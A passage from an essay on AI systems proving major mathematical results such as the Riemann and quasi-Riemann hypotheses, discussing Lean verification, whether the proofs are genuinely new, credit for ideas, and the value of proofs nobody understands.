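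Each of these tools was known, and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had developed some of the techniques for a different problem. The route was new, especially the discovery that μ and the Gauss sums would combine in a way that made the old symmetry usable. Xie classes this as a combination that leans towards being new. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts.

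People then did most of the checking. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn said he believed a companion manuscript, known for the number 11/12, was correct, and that he was reviewing the argument with others. William Banks and Bryce Kerr soon wrote papers explaining and simplifying related parts of the work. The full Riemann hypothesis was proved a month later. It implies the result for the zeta function, so that result holds even if OpenAI's argument has a gap.

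### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by his account, he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

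The organisations behind Lean endorsed the proof the next day. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that other mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, in case one had a fault. They also confirmed that the code states the Riemann hypothesis.

That last check is essential, because Lean only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. Suppose a programmer mistakenly defined "prime" to mean "odd". Lean would accept a one-line proof that every even number is the sum of two primes, since any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1). Critics of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof questioned whether its formal statement matched the original problem. With the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read only the statement and its definitions, and a computer could check the millions of other lines.

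Lean catches human mistakes just as well. Alessandro Masullo had published a purported 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he wrote without AI. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. The argument also depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it assumed what it set out to prove.

### Whether recombination explains it

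A defender of the coverage argument would most naturally reply that these systems recombined known techniques on an enormous scale. This is clearly true of the quasi-Riemann proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that Alpöge's proof seems to draw on the full power of modern number theory, and that the unforced Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes experts expected.

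But the coverage argument holds only if the training text contained the solution or a close variant, or if recombining familiar parts takes no ability to handle what is new. Dunn and Radziwiłł knew their own tools better than anyone and hadn't found this use for them, and they were the people most likely to have seen a close variant of the proof if one had existed. And if combining the tools takes no ability to handle what is new, then much of the best work in number theory doesn't take that ability either.

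The reply is stronger as a claim about concepts. Most of these proofs use ideas that people had already named and studied, so they don't pass Benson-Tilsen's test of whether mathematicians adopt new concepts from a model. Alpöge thinks the real lesson of his proof is that mathematics still lacks the right concepts, and he hopes people will find them in it. The unit-distance disproof is perhaps the best evidence against the reply, because experts singled out its method as novel. The original version of Ruthenis's exception for mathematics now looks very close to being triggered, but his later, narrower version does not.

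### How much the search explains

Another reply is that a system which makes millions of attempts, with a checker to pick out the good ones, doesn't need to be clever. Suppose a proof requires 100 correct choices, with ten plausible options each time. Guessing at random would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, enough for 130 million attempts of 1,000 tokens each. To expect one success from that many independent attempts, a system would have to make each choice correctly with probability p, where

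p¹⁰⁰ × 130,000,000 = 1,

which gives p ≈ 0.83. Chance alone would give 0.1. The numbers are invented, apart from the token count, but they show how little sheer volume can achieve without good judgement at every step.

If a checker approved each right choice immediately, even random guessing would need at most 100 × 10 = 1,000 tries. Lean can confirm that an intermediate claim is true, but a true claim may not help complete the proof. OpenAI's agents also had their Navier–Stokes proof before GPT-6 Astra formalised it, so Lean mainly confirmed the result. This reply fits the Hadamard matrices better, since a program can test each candidate table instantly.

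Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, compares the systems to research teams, in which some agents propose strategies and break problems into parts while others supervise and abandon dead ends. In one of Liu's examples, GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a known theorem in geometry, even with expert guidance. The same model found one in 20 hours, without help, when a program called Pharos organised its agents like a research group. Liu helped to build such programs and chose the examples, but the comparison suggests that part of the ability belongs to the whole system. This is relevant to what a fixed model can do by itself, but much less to whether the proofs were new.

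### Chosen problems and borrowed ideas

People still decided which problems to attack, which deserves credit and may be the harder skill. But Riemann's question had been public since 1859, and choosing it again gave the system no hint of the answer. Steering provides more of a hint. Alpöge's choice of setting narrowed the search, and the rumour that started OpenAI's project suggested that some of the prize problems were within reach. People also don't always choose the theorem that the system ends up with. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had come up with another result about the zeta function along the way.

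If a model uses a published theorem without citing it, the people who proved the theorem have a fair complaint, but the model's proof is still new. Uncredited work undermines the test if the key idea came from someone's private drafts and reached the model through its training data. In that case the problem wasn't fully open for that model, even though the public had never seen a solution. After OpenAI released ten results in August, researchers said that key ideas might have come from their unpublished work.

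Navier–Stokes is the least convincing of the famous cases. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had judged that Alpöge and Buckmaster's method would probably extend to Navier–Stokes, so if their sessions had somehow influenced the model, it would have had much less left to discover. The quasi-Riemann proof is more convincing because the techniques it borrowed were public and the result surprised their inventors.

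The usual ways of establishing who proved a theorem first are also changing. A post on Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, describes mathematicians using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly. According to Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get the million-dollar prize.

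### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such results are not an achievement for mathematics. In their view, a proof is something people can share and understand. It gives readers a reason to believe the theorem without having to trust anyone, and it passes on ideas they can use elsewhere. A 17-million-line file that only a machine has read does neither. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long championed Lean, admitted that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

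Tao holds a milder version of this view. He calls solving a problem a "proxy goal" for the real goal of understanding. Nearly all mathematicians would agree that a proof nobody has read lacks something, but this objection is about the proof's value. A theorem that nobody understands may be worth little to mathematicians, yet the system that proved it still did something it could not have learned how to do from any existing text.

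The objection does make newness harder to judge, because people can't say which of the proof's ideas are old until they can follow the argument. The argument is quickly becoming easier to follow. Within ten days of the announcement, Anthropic staff and Claude had cut the Riemann proof to about 300,000 lines, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that marks the steps still taken on trust. The company Axiom had also extended the method to a related hypothesis, though its result depends on three published theorems that it hasn't formalised. If the ideas turn out to be useful to people, De Toffoli and Duede's complaint will apply only to the first version of the proof.

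### Where there is no checker

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well, because a computer can tell a correct proof from a wrong one. Without that, users have to find the few good answers among many bad ones. Suppose a model's solutions to hard problems are right 9% of the time. A perfect checker lets through only those. A human reviewer who accepts 95% of the right answers and wrongly accepts 20% of the others would end up with a pile in which only

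(0.09 × 0.95) / (0.09 × 0.95 + 0.91 × 0.20) ≈ 32%

were right. The model would be just as able to find a good answer, but its users would benefit far less.

Models are not yet reliable reviewers. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking program Liu helped develop, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in eleven of the company's preprints. In another case, three leading systems reviewed a number theory paper for twelve rounds without finding an error that OSVerify then caught. These examples come from a developer of the program, but they concern mathematics, where arguments are more explicit than in almost any other field and errors should be easier to find.

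Discovery is possible without a formal checker. People checked the unit-distance disproof by reading it, and experts graded the ten research lemmas. These cases needed an argument that a specialist could follow and judge in a reasonable time. Much of theoretical physics and computer science relies on such arguments, so the success may well extend to those fields. It is less clear how far it extends to history, management or medicine, where a wrong answer can look sensible for years.

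Pagel mentions that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity in November after months of work with GPT-6 Astra. Mathematicians can check whether the theory's equations are consistent, but only observation can show whether they describe the world.
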